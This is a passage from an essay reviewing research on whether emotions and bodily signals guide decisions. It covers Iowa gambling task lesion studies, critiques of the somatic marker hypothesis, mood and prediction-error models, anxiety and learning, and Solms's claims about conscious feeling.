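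Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy people tried all the decks, went back to A and B for a while, and gradually moved to C and D. The patients kept preferring A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain did as well as the healthy group, although several had poor memories. Elliot did no better when he took the test again a month later, the day after that, and six months later.

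The same group then measured skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game (*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, 1996). Both the patients and the healthy people sweated after wins and losses, but only the healthy people also began to sweat in the few seconds before they picked from a bad deck.

In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the researchers repeatedly stopped the game to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. Dunn and colleagues say that ten healthy people and six patients took part. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around card 50 and a clear idea of the game by around card 80. The researchers reported that these players started sweating before bad choices, and choosing better, even before they had a hunch. About 30 per cent of the healthy players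 chose well without ever working the game out, whereas half the patients worked it out but still chose badly.

The researchers interpreted the results as showing that unconscious biases guided behaviour before conscious knowledge did. That would support the signal claim and count against the feeling claim, since the marker would be influencing choices without the player feeling it. But the experiment did not test this directly. The researchers used the answers to classify what players knew about the decks, not to find out whether they noticed their bodily reactions. A player who could not explain what was wrong with deck B might still have felt uneasy when reaching for it.

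### What the players knew

The questions in the 1997 experiment were very open, and people often don't mention a suspicion they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a much more detailed questionnaire. The second group had to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one.

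Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had paid the player best so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and decks A and B are ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that point is responding sensibly to the evidence.

With the finer questions, most players knew of a good deck at every check, starting with the first, after card 20. They reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Nearly everyone who chose well could give figures that would have justified the choice. Students who got the original questions gave answers much like those in 1997, so the difference probably came from the questions. Maia and McClelland add that the most striking 1997 result, for the period before players had any hunch, was not statistically significant.

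This removes most of the evidence that players chose well without conscious knowledge. Maia and McClelland accept that it doesn't show the knowledge guided the players' choices. Players might choose by one process and consult their memories only when someone asks.

The sweating could also be a response to how much a deck's results vary. Decks A and B lose money overall, but their results also vary more than those of C and D. To separate the two explanations, Tomb and colleagues changed the pay-offs so that the good decks varied more. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but if sweating can mean either "good" or "bad", the brain needs another signal to distinguish them.

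In 2005, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied to Maia and McClelland in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*. They said the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, consciously or unconsciously, not whether the player knows the game. They also asked why patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat, if sweating comes from that knowledge.

The first point accurately reflects Damasio's earlier writings, which allowed for both conscious and unconscious markers. But Dunn and colleagues call it something of a retreat, because Damasio's group had often stressed unconscious markers and had used the card game as evidence for them. The question about the patients is harder to answer. Maia and McClelland had suggested that the damage might cut the connections through which knowledge affects both choices and sweating. That would explain the patients'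 results without appealing to somatic markers, but it doesn't establish what those connections normally carry, which could be an emotional signal.

The two sides disagreed about when players know that a deck is bad, which is different from feeling bad about it. A player can calmly report that deck B loses money. So even if Maia and McClelland are right, their result does not support the claim that feelings are needed. It shows that players were conscious of something useful, but this may have been a belief about the cards rather than a feeling.

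### Giving up an early favourite

In the Iowa gambling task, deck B looks good at first. Maia and McClelland describe the $1,250 penalty as coming only after nine cards in a row that each pay $100. A player who has learned to prefer the deck must then learn to avoid it. Perhaps patients with ventromedial damage can learn that a deck is good but have trouble adjusting when it turns bad.

Fellows and Farah (2005) tested this idea in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*. They changed the order of the cards so that decks A and B no longer had an early advantage, but kept the rest of the game the same. According to Dunn and colleagues, the patients now did as well as healthy people. The shuffled game still had hidden penalties and uncertain pay-offs, so patients without somatic markers should have struggled with it too.

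Simpler experiments fit this explanation. In one by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and not another. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the patients could say that the rule had changed but kept responding as before. Patients who had more trouble with the swap also tended to have more trouble in daily life.

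In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues said that giving up a rewarded choice needs a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. This shows that a problem with reversal is compatible with the hypothesis, but not that the stop signal comes from the body or a simulation of the body. It also does not explain why the same patients could choose between good and bad decks in the shuffled game. Bechara and colleagues also pointed out that many of their patients did very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires people to change course. This objection may not be decisive, because the card-sorting test changes which rule applies, whereas Rolls's experiment made something good become bad.

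Some evidence suggests that the patients' problem goes beyond reversal. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes a version of the game in which the punishments came first and the rewards were delayed. Healthy people moved towards the good decks, but the patients again kept choosing the bad ones. However, this version may not rule out a reversal problem, since the bad decks presumably also looked better at first.

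The patients left a deck after a big penalty, as healthy people did, but came back to it sooner and more often. Stout and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices and concluded that the latest result influenced the patients more than the whole record of results did.

The learning rule from the first section shows how that could go wrong. Suppose two players each draw nine winning cards from deck B, then the $1,250 penalty, then four more winning cards. One player averages all the results, which gives about $11 a card, well below the $25 that the good decks pay in the long run. The other starts with an expectation of zero and uses a learning rate of 0.5, so the latest card counts for half. This player's estimate falls to −$525 after the penalty but is back up to $61 four cards later, higher than any estimate for deck C or D could be. The second player therefore returns to deck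 B, much as the patients did, through a calculation that doesn't require feelings.

### People whose bodies send weaker signals

If bodily reactions guide choices, people who lack them should choose badly. Heims and colleagues gave the card game to six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that damages the nerves that automatically control the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Dunn and colleagues report that these patients chose better than the healthy comparison group. People with spinal cord injuries in the neck, which block much of the sensation from the body, did as well as healthy people. In another study, 20 people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord did slightly worse than a healthy group, but that study had appeared only as a conference abstract.

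Damasio's hypothesis can still be consistent with these results because the "as if" loop does not need the body. Some patients may also have learned to rely on this loop after years of illness. But people with long-standing autonomic failure have less grey matter in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, two areas that help to represent the state of the body, so it is less likely that a normal "as if" loop was making up for what they had lost. Dunn and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is very hard to disprove because no practical experiment could block both the "as if" loop and every signal from the body.

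Healthy people provide similar evidence. Crone and colleagues gave 96 students a modified version of the card game and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players sweated more before choosing from the bad decks, yet the moderate players also learned to prefer the good decks. Other bodily signals, such as tension in the face, may have helped them. Conversely, RMB, a patient with frontal damage, did badly at the card game despite having normal emotional reactions to pictures.

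Dunn and colleagues conclude that the somatic marker hypothesis needs more evidence to remain tenable, and that the card game can no longer be its main support. They are more favourable to the weaker idea that emotion can guide decisions. A player's conscious sense that "this deck is bad" would count as such guidance. Their assessment seems about right. The experiments on bodily feedback are mainly evidence against the claim that the signal has to travel through the body. They are weaker evidence on whether the signal has to be a feeling, because people with autonomic failure may well have felt uneasy about deck B without sweating.

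### A larger group of patients

The first studies involved very few patients. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 studies of the card game, covering 994 people with brain injuries and 1,194 without. On average, the people with injuries scored 0.57 standard deviations lower, a moderate difference. The groups did not differ in the first 20 cards, when everyone is still guessing, but differed in every later part of the game.

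Smaller studies tended to find larger differences, which can happen when researchers are less likely to publish small studies with disappointing results. After Moore and colleagues corrected for this, the estimated difference fell to 0.20 standard deviations, with a range from 0.59 worse to 0.20 better, which is compatible with either a sizeable problem or none.

Too few studies gave enough detail to compare injuries in different parts of the brain, the comparison most needed to test Damasio's hypothesis. The results of individual studies conflict. In one, only patients with ventromedial damage did worse than healthy people. In others, patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did just as badly, and so did people who had had a stroke in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Another study found no deficit in 15 patients with frontal damage.

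A low score on the card game does not point specifically to missing emotion if many kinds of brain injury can cause it. The task also requires attention and memory. Bechara and colleagues accepted in 2005 that damage to the upper, outer part of the frontal lobes could lower scores by impairing working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They had found that patients with ventromedial damage could score poorly even when their working memory was intact, so the same low score may have different causes in different patients.

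### When patients made better investments

Losing emotional reactions seems to help in some situations. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, retell Damasio's story of a patient with ventromedial damage who was driving on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was wrong and steered gently across the ice.

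Shiv and colleagues tested the idea with an investment game. Each participant started with $20 and had 20 chances to invest a dollar. They lost the dollar if a coin landed heads and received $2.50 if it landed tails. An invested dollar therefore returned $1.25 on average, and someone who invested every time had only about a 13 per cent chance of ending up with less than $20.

The researchers compared 19 healthy people, seven patients with damage to areas not involved in emotion, and 15 patients with damage to emotion-related areas: the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala, or the insula and neighbouring body-sensing cortex. All 15 had done badly at the card game.

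| | Emotion-related damage | Healthy | Other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after losing a dollar | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average money at the end | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

All three groups at first invested at close to the ideal rate. The healthy people and the patients with other damage then became more cautious, especially after a loss, while the patients with emotion-related damage kept investing as before. They were correct to do so, because losing one toss of a fair coin doesn't change the odds of the next.

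The percentages are better evidence than the money, because some groups had luckier coin tosses than others. Given how often they invested, the patients with emotion-related damage could expect to finish with about $24.20 and the healthy people with about $22.90. More than half of the actual gap was due to luck. But luck cannot explain why those patients kept investing after losses and the other groups didn't.

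The patients' choices in the two games are hard to explain by saying that they ignore what has just happened. Doing so would help with coins and hurt with cards, but in the model of the card game, the latest result influenced patients too much. Perhaps they ignore a lost dollar but react to a large penalty, or perhaps they like risk. A taste for risk would lead them to invest more in the coin game and to choose decks A and B, whose results vary most, in the card game. The evidence for this is mixed. When Sanfey and colleagues gave patients with ventromedial damage a choice between decks that differed in risk but paid the same on average, some preferred the risky decks and others avoided them.

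The two games also differ in what the players know. In the coin game, everyone knew the odds and could in principle work out the best policy before the first toss. The card game is usually counted as a test of decisions under ambiguity, as in *Decision‐making impairments under ambiguous and risky situations in patients with prefrontal tumor*, because players don't know the odds and learn about the deck from penalties. Unease after a loss is useful when players can learn from the loss, but otherwise it makes their decisions worse. This would explain why the same patients could be worse at the card game and better at the coin game.

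Shiv and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously because they did not test whether knowing the odds makes the difference. They could have tested this by giving the same patients a coin that might be biased, or one that became biased halfway through. If unease helps people notice change, the healthy group should then do better, because continuing to invest after a long run of losses would no longer be wise.

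The advantage is also narrow, because very few decisions in ordinary life come with known odds and pay-offs. Shiv told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2005) that people with such brain damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

### Several losses from one injury

Surgery or a stroke can impair several mental functions at once. The ventromedial area receives information from all the senses and can trigger bodily reactions. Damasio himself notes that nearby cortex helps to signal reward. Reversal experiments suggest that the area also helps people change their choices when rewards change. *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007), a review subtitled "The accountant joins the executive", draws on studies of economic behaviour. If the area tracks what each option is worth, a patient who lost it could make terrible decisions whether or not feelings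 matter.

Elliot's case has the same weakness as the first section's imaginary drug, which stopped people from registering carbon dioxide. The damage may have removed an emotional feeling, the bodily reaction behind it and the brain's calculation of value all at once. His bad decisions show that something he lost was necessary, but not which of these.

It isn't certain how much feeling some of the patients had lost. Shiv and colleagues chose them by the location of their brain damage and their low scores for emotional intelligence, and did not ask what they felt when they lost a dollar. Patient B, whose insula and amygdala had been destroyed on both sides, still seemed to have a full range of emotions. Some of Shiv's patients had damage to one of these areas, so they may also have felt their losses.

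The best lesion evidence that flexible decisions need feelings probably comes from patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They apparently lacked the emotional reaction, as one would expect if knowledge has to be felt before it can guide action. But people may use different records in the brain to describe a deck and to choose from it. A computer program could store a correct description of deck B in one file and use another, outdated file to choose cards. It would report that the deck was bad and keep drawing from it until the second file was updated.

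To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need patients who have lost the unease but can still learn the values of options and adjust normally when those values reverse. If such patients still chose badly when the odds were unknown, that would be much stronger evidence that the feeling itself matters.

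## Moods, stress and learning in healthy people

Healthy people have their feelings, bodily reactions and reasoning intact, and researchers can ask them how they feel as they make a series of choices. If feelings are error signals, the feelings they report should improve or worsen as things go better or worse, and should help predict what they do next.

Even a perfect match would not show that the feeling influences the choice. A speedometer tracks a car's speed without affecting it. To test for influence, researchers have to change the feeling and see whether the choice changes. Such experiments have had much less consistent results.

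### Happiness in a gambling game

In Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, 26 people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they used a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. Their initial £20 grew to £28.51 on average, but they ended the game no happier than they began it. Their happiness depended on recent expectations and surprises:

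$$\text{happiness}_t = w_0 + w_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}C_j + w_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}E_j + w_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}P_j$$

Here $C_j$ is the certain sum, if the player took it on trial $j$. If the player gambled instead, $E_j$ is the gamble's average payoff and $P_j$ is the prediction error, the actual payoff minus that average. The weights $w$ set how much each of these matters, and the forgetting factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of earlier trials fades.

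Suppose each pound of expectation adds 4 points of happiness and each pound of prediction error adds 8. These weights are invented, but Rutledge and colleagues also found a larger weight for prediction errors than for expectations.

| Gamble | Expected | Result | Prediction error | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £1 | £2 | +£1 | 4 + 8 = +12 |
| Win £2 or nothing | £1 | £0 | −£1 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
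| Lose £2 or nothing | −£1 | £0 | +£1 | −4 + 8 = +4 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | −£1 | −£2 | −£1 | −4 − 8 = −12 |

Getting nothing is a disappointment in one gamble and a relief in the other, but neither feeling lasts long. With the average forgetting factor of 0.61, only 8 per cent of an effect remains five trials later, so the 12 points from winning £2 shrink to about 1 point.

The model explained 47 per cent of the variation in the average player's ratings. It also fit the ratings of 22 people who could see their total earnings throughout, so players were probably not just reporting how much they had won. It fit the ratings of 21 people who saw the results of only half their gambles, and of 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. With weights taken from the scanner group, the model explained more than 23 per cent of the variation for the typical player in the other experiments.

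Happiness in this game therefore behaves like an error signal, but not quite the one in Solms's theory. Solms measures error from a fixed settling point, whereas the players' reference point moved with each gamble. Money has no settling point, so the game can't show whether people would adapt to cold or thirst in the same way.

Later studies have mostly supported the model. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists a preregistered study from 2021 that confirmed most of the results. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* describes a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where students' feelings about their marks depended more on what they had expected than on the marks themselves. In Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a version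 of the model that allowed for gradual drift explained 64 to 69 per cent of the variation in mood in three non-clinical groups (1,026 people in all). Surprises affected mood less in people with more traits specific to depression, and slightly more in people with more traits specific to anxiety.

Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, however, found only a weak link between mood and recent results in volunteers given a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz or a set of puzzles. The average correlation between mood and the last three results was 0.08 in the lottery, 0.21 in the quiz and 0.24 in the puzzles. The best model left out expectations, and for nearly half the lottery players it did no better than a straight line through their ratings. The volunteers also made a separate decision about effort, delay or risk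 between each result and the next mood rating, which may have weakened the link. Still, the finding that mood follows results seems better supported than the finding that it follows results relative to expectations.

### When there is something to learn

Rutledge's players knew the odds, so they learned nothing from winning or losing. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) asked 75 people to choose repeatedly between two racing cars. The prize for each car appeared on the screen and varied at random, but the players had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In one version the better car won 80 per cent of the time throughout, while in the other the two cars swapped odds every 20 races.

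If a player gives a car an 80 per cent chance, a win is a surprise of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a loss is a surprise of −0.8. The size of the prize doesn't affect either number, and it doesn't help predict who will win the next race. Happiness tracked this surprise about winning more closely than it tracked the surprise in points. So the players' feelings tracked the information they could learn from, as Solms's theory would predict.

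However, their choices adapted to the changing odds, but their happiness did not. The average learning rate was 0.16 when the odds were stable and 0.47 when they kept changing. At these rates, a result keeps 42 per cent of its original influence on choices after five more races with stable odds, but only 4 per cent with changing odds. Past results affected happiness for about as long in both versions. Players choosing only by how happy recent races had made them would therefore have been no quicker to abandon a car when the odds were changing. The real players must have used some other record of the results. A brief feeling after each race could still have contributed to that record, because happiness was rated only every three or four races and the ratings could have missed it.

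### Stress near even odds

Solms's phrase "felt uncertainty" suggests that people should feel worst when they know least about what will happen. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), 45 people saw one of two rocks on each of 320 trials and guessed whether there was a snake underneath. Each snake came with a painful electric shock. A correct guess earned 5 pence but did not prevent the shock. The odds of a snake changed every 26 to 38 trials, and participants rated their stress 65 times.

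The researchers used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was. If this probability is $p$, the uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 90 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. Stress was highest near 50 per cent, even though a 90 per cent chance means more shocks. Pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that uncertainty in its ordinary sense is stressful when the possible outcome is pain. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (2026) likewise reports stronger psychological and bodily responses to an uncertain stressor than to a standard laboratory one. But stress differs from feeling bad. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a shock may be less tense but more miserable than someone with a 50 per cent chance of one. In Pattisapu and colleagues' terms, the ratings may have measured arousal more than valence.

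Participants whose stress followed uncertainty more closely also guessed better, with a correlation of 0.37. De Berker and colleagues suggest that stress may help people learn under threat. But people who understood the odds better would guess better and have stress that followed uncertainty more closely, even if the stress didn't help them learn. Stress also followed the randomness that no learning could remove more closely than it followed people's doubts about the odds. If stress exists to make people gather information, it should follow those doubts more closely, because information can reduce them.

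People can also enjoy uncertainty. Football supporters often prefer a close match to one with a predictable result, and children playing hide-and-seek would be bored if they always knew where to look. By the same formula, uncertainty is greatest when the two teams are evenly matched, which is also when many supporters find a match most exciting.

Even in the gambling game, people became happier after choosing a gamble with a positive average payoff, whether or not they saw the result. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that people tend to like successful predictions in experiments on perception, whereas in gambling a large prediction error can be good news. Uncertainty probably makes people more alert, and whether that is pleasant depends on what they stand to gain or lose and whether they can influence the outcome.

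### When an offer feels worse than expected

Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall, in *Emotion Prediction Errors Guide Socially Adaptive Behavior* (2021), tested whether feelings and rewards together predict choices better than rewards alone. They used the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a dollar and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Before seeing each offer, participants predicted how much it would be and how they would feel about it. Afterwards they marked how they actually felt on a grid running from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to alert.

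Someone who expects 40 cents and is offered 10 has a reward prediction error of −30 cents. If they also expected to feel fairly pleased and now feel angry, their emotion prediction error is negative too. In the first two experiments, with 364 and 228 people, a shortfall in pleasantness predicted rejection of the offer better than a shortfall in money did. In a third experiment, 73 people could also redistribute the money in other ways, and the two shortfalls predicted rejection about equally well.

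In a fourth experiment, 146 people at risk of depression relied less on emotion errors than 205 healthy people did, but about as much on reward errors. They also rejected fewer unfair offers and more fair ones. This suggests that the two kinds of error can affect choices separately, although depression changes much more than emotion.

None of these experiments changed the participants' feelings while keeping everything else the same. Someone might judge an offer insulting, and that judgement might cause both the anger and the rejection. Reward errors and errors in pleasantness were also closely correlated (0.80), so reported disappointment may partly have been a better measure of what the offer was worth to that person. The same difficulty applies to *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016), in which people's emotional reactions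 to unequal rewards predicted how generous they were in a separate game.

A newer experiment, reported in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors* (Heffner, Frömer and colleagues, 2025), bears more directly on uncertainty. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp as people learned how different partners behaved. Emotion errors were associated with choices when people knew little about a partner, which is when Solms would expect feelings to matter. One brain signal mainly followed reward errors, while another, the P3b, followed emotion errors more consistently and was linked to the next choice.

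In *Emotion and prediction errors* (2025), Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues question whether the emotion error, the gap between expected and actual feeling, itself matters. When the analysis included both the emotion error and the actual feeling, only the actual feeling predicted behaviour. The P3b brain signal also depended on the size of the emotion error, not on whether the partner's behaviour felt better or worse than expected. Such a signal could prompt someone to pay attention, but it could not indicate whether to trust the partner.

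### Moods that spread to other choices

Moods outlast the events that cause them. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, think this can be an advantage, although it looks like a defect in an error signal. After good rain, all the fruit trees in a wood may carry more fruit. An animal that learned about each tree separately would be slow to recognize the general increase. If the first few pleasant surprises put the animal in a good mood, and the mood makes later fruit seem better, its expectations will rise faster.

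Suppose each tree used to have 4 fruits and now has 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, as in the first section's example, the animal's expectation rises to 4.6 after one visit. If a good mood makes 10 fruits seem like 14, the expectation rises to 5. The animal doesn't need to know that rain caused the change. But the mood has to fade once expectations have caught up, or the animal will come to expect 14 fruits from a tree with 10. A bad mood that lasts too long can prolong itself, because it makes ordinary results seem like further disappointments.

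The same mechanism will mislead an animal if its mood has nothing to do with the trees. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, created such a mood in people with a wheel of fortune that was unrelated to the choices they were learning about. Participants learned about one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on the wheel, and then learned about another set with similar odds. Among those who described their moods as unstable, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the win, and losers preferred the ones they had played before the loss. This is evidence that changing a feeling can change a choice, though a $7 win might also make people feel lucky or worry less about small losses.

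Attempts to find similar effects have had mixed results. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* (2024) describes two studies in which the wheel changed people's moods but did not significantly affect how well they learned, although preferences did differ a day or two later. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (2020) found that a good mood affected learning in people taking SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. In *What is in the feedback?* (2015), people whom the researchers had made sad learned as well as everyone else. In *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding*, Brown (2026) paired choices with pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. The pictures changed how strongly the brain's responses followed prediction errors but barely changed what the 56 participants did.

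Carrillo and colleagues also estimated how much mood changed the way people perceived their results, and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Opposite effects in different people could have cancelled out, but simulations showed that this part of the model was hard to estimate, and people's scores were not stable over two weeks. The evidence that events change mood is much stronger than the evidence that mood then changes learning.

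### Anxiety and changing odds

Someone whose usual bus is late has to decide whether it was bad luck or a sign that the service has got worse. People should learn quickly from bad results when the odds are changing, and slowly when the odds are stable and the results vary by chance. In a 2015 experiment by Browning and colleagues, described in *Modeling Trait Anxiety*, people chose between two actions to avoid something unpleasant. The odds stayed the same in one part of the experiment and reversed at regular intervals in the other. *Expecting the unexpected* reports that anxious people's learning rates differed little between the two parts.

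One explanation is that anxious people mistake bad luck for real change. They would then change buses after a single delay, so they could hardly react any faster if the service really got worse. In Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, anxiety about stress that people felt unable to control was associated with a stronger expectation of change and poorer learning about rewards.

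The wider evidence is inconsistent. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) divides it into studies where anxious people learn at unusual rates in general, studies where they fail to adjust their rates, and studies that find no relationship. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (2025) found some signs that anxious people react to noise as if it were change, but only under some conditions. *Associations between aversive learning processes and transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2020) found only small effects in a large sample from the general population, and people with more physical symptoms of anxiety tended to overestimate how safe they were.

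Comparing anxious and calm people cannot show that anxiety causes differences in how they learn. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying fear-biased adaptation learning in changing environments* (2023) comes closer, because the experimenters decided when fearful cues appeared. With neutral cues, people learned faster when the odds changed often, but with fearful cues this adjustment disappeared in both experiments. The cues might have distracted people without frightening them, but if fear was responsible, it made them less flexible. Fear could still be useful when it comes from the problem at hand, as in a burning building.

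### Choosing without known odds

Players could learn the odds in the tasks with rocks, cars and slot machines. In *Neural Systems Responding to Degrees of Uncertainty in Human Decision-Making*, Hsu and colleagues (2005) scanned people as they considered bets like Ellsberg's, with either known or unknown odds. The amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, were more active when the odds were unknown. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex were less averse to unknown odds than patients with damage elsewhere.

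These results fit the idea that unease makes people avoid bets with unknown odds. But the amygdala also responds to things that are new or important, so its activity does not show that anyone felt uneasy. By Savage's axioms, people who treat bets with known and unknown odds alike choose more consistently, so the patients' indifference was not obviously a handicap.

Unlike someone placing bets in a scanner, a person thinking of leaving a job to open a bakery has no list of possible outcomes. Tuckett and Nikolic (2017), in *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty*, propose that people in this position use stories. In conviction narrative theory, the would-be baker uses rules of thumb and beliefs about cause and effect to imagine how the plan might turn out. Picturing a queue at the door is exciting, while picturing unsold bread at closing time is unpleasant.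 The baker acts when the story supports enough conviction.

Imagined events can change what people value. Turhan (2026), in *New publication in Nature Communications*, summarises a study in which people imagined pleasant meetings with others. When a meeting was more pleasant to imagine than they had expected, they came to value the person they imagined meeting more, and their striatum was active much as it is when people learn from real rewards. The study did not test whether their new preferences were wiser than their old ones.

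Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett developed the theory further in *Conviction Narrative Theory* (2023). A critic who prefers probabilities can reply that the baker's excitement and dread amount to rough estimates of how likely and how valuable each future is. The theory's defenders can correctly answer that nobody can give a probability to a future they have not thought of, but feelings have the same limit, since the baker cannot dread a problem that never came to mind. Memory and imagination produce the possible futures, and feelings can only help to choose among them.

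Conviction can also be misplaced. Tuckett and Nikolic distinguish a "divided" state of mind, in which people keep their doubts out of mind, from an "integrated" one, in which they can consider the attractions and the doubts together. A baker in a divided state may feel more certain because they don't think about the bread that could go unsold. Conviction gets people to stop deliberating and act, as a coin toss can, but it improves their decisions only if it is stronger for plans that are more likely to work.

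## Whether the signal has to be conscious

Solms's second claim is that emotional signals guide decisions because the animal feels them. His main argument starts from the fact that some perception and learning happen without awareness. A complete account of how the brain sees would therefore not explain why seeing comes with experience. The philosopher David Chalmers calls explaining this the hard problem of consciousness, and asks why the processing doesn't go on "in the dark".

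Solms replies that Chalmers was looking at the wrong function. Vision can be unconscious, but "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling"? If every feeling is felt, then explaining the mechanism of feeling also explains why there is an experience.

Every feeling is felt because of what the word means, and Solms himself calls feeling "conscious by definition" in a seminar abstract. Every licensed driver also has a licence by definition, yet people without one can still drive. Similarly, something unconscious might be able to do the job Solms gives to feelings, which is to register whether things are getting better or worse and guide the next choice.

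In his précis, Solms denies that his point is only about words, and cites the small brainstem lesions that abolish consciousness. He thinks the same region generates affect, so he regards its activity as intrinsically conscious. If he is right, affect from this region always comes with experience. Even then, the experience might not affect behaviour, because the brain activity alone could make someone turn round in a room full of carbon dioxide.

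### What Solms concedes

In his 2019 paper, Solms conceded that a non-conscious mechanism could conceivably do the job of feelings, just as animals can get about without legs. This gives up the necessity claim and leaves him defending the feeling claim as a fact about how vertebrates happen to work. A definition can't establish such a fact. One reason to believe that people use their legs to walk is that they stop walking when both legs are in plaster. A similar test for feelings would be whether people who registered carbon dioxide but didn't feel suffocated would fail to leave the room.

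Solms does not stick to this concession consistently. Earlier in the same paper, he calls it "perverse" to ask why affective arousal doesn't go on without any inner feel. But if a non-conscious state could serve the same function, the question is reasonable. His 2026 paper with colleagues also moves back towards the necessity claim.

### Faces that nobody noticed

If an emotional reaction can change people's choices when they feel nothing, then at least some of emotion's effects on decisions do not require feeling. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, looked for such a reaction in 39 students. The students judged whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, another appeared for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for the students to notice. The hidden faces were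 happy for some students, angry for others and neutral for the rest.

After eight hidden faces, the students poured themselves an unfamiliar lemon-lime drink and drank as much as they liked. They also rated their mood, either just before the drink or just after it. These are the researchers' estimates for students who were thirstier than average:

| | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
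| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones, but they did not report a better mood. Their mood ratings were slightly lower after the happy faces, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Students who were less thirsty than average drank an estimated 17 ml after happy faces and 34 ml after angry ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. In a later test, the students picked which of two faces had just flashed on the screen and were right 51.6 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

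In a second study, 29 students took a single sip of the drink. Those who rated it immediately would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. The students also rated 20 feelings, such as excited, scared and irritable, and none of these ratings differed significantly.

Winkielman and colleagues concluded that basic emotional reactions can be unconscious. This fits LeDoux's view that survival circuits can guide behaviour without any feeling. In *Unconscious emotion*, Winkielman and Berridge (2004) add that the brain systems for these reactions probably evolved before those for conscious awareness. Solms believes nearly the reverse, that affect was the first form of consciousness.

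The effect on drinking was large, but the studies were small. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same students, showing happy faces to those who had seen angry ones and vice versa, the faces had no significant effect in either study. The mood result is also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, thirsty students' mood after happy faces could have been anywhere from 2 points lower to 0.7 points higher than after angry faces. A large improvement in mood is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

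The second study could also have missed a brief or slight change in feeling. Students who filled in the mood questionnaire before rating the drink would pay 33 cents for it after happy faces and 34 cents after angry ones, so the effect on price had gone by then. The students who did show the effect rated their mood only after rating the drink, when any brief change in feeling might have gone too. Only about 15 students rated their mood straight away, too few to detect a slight change.

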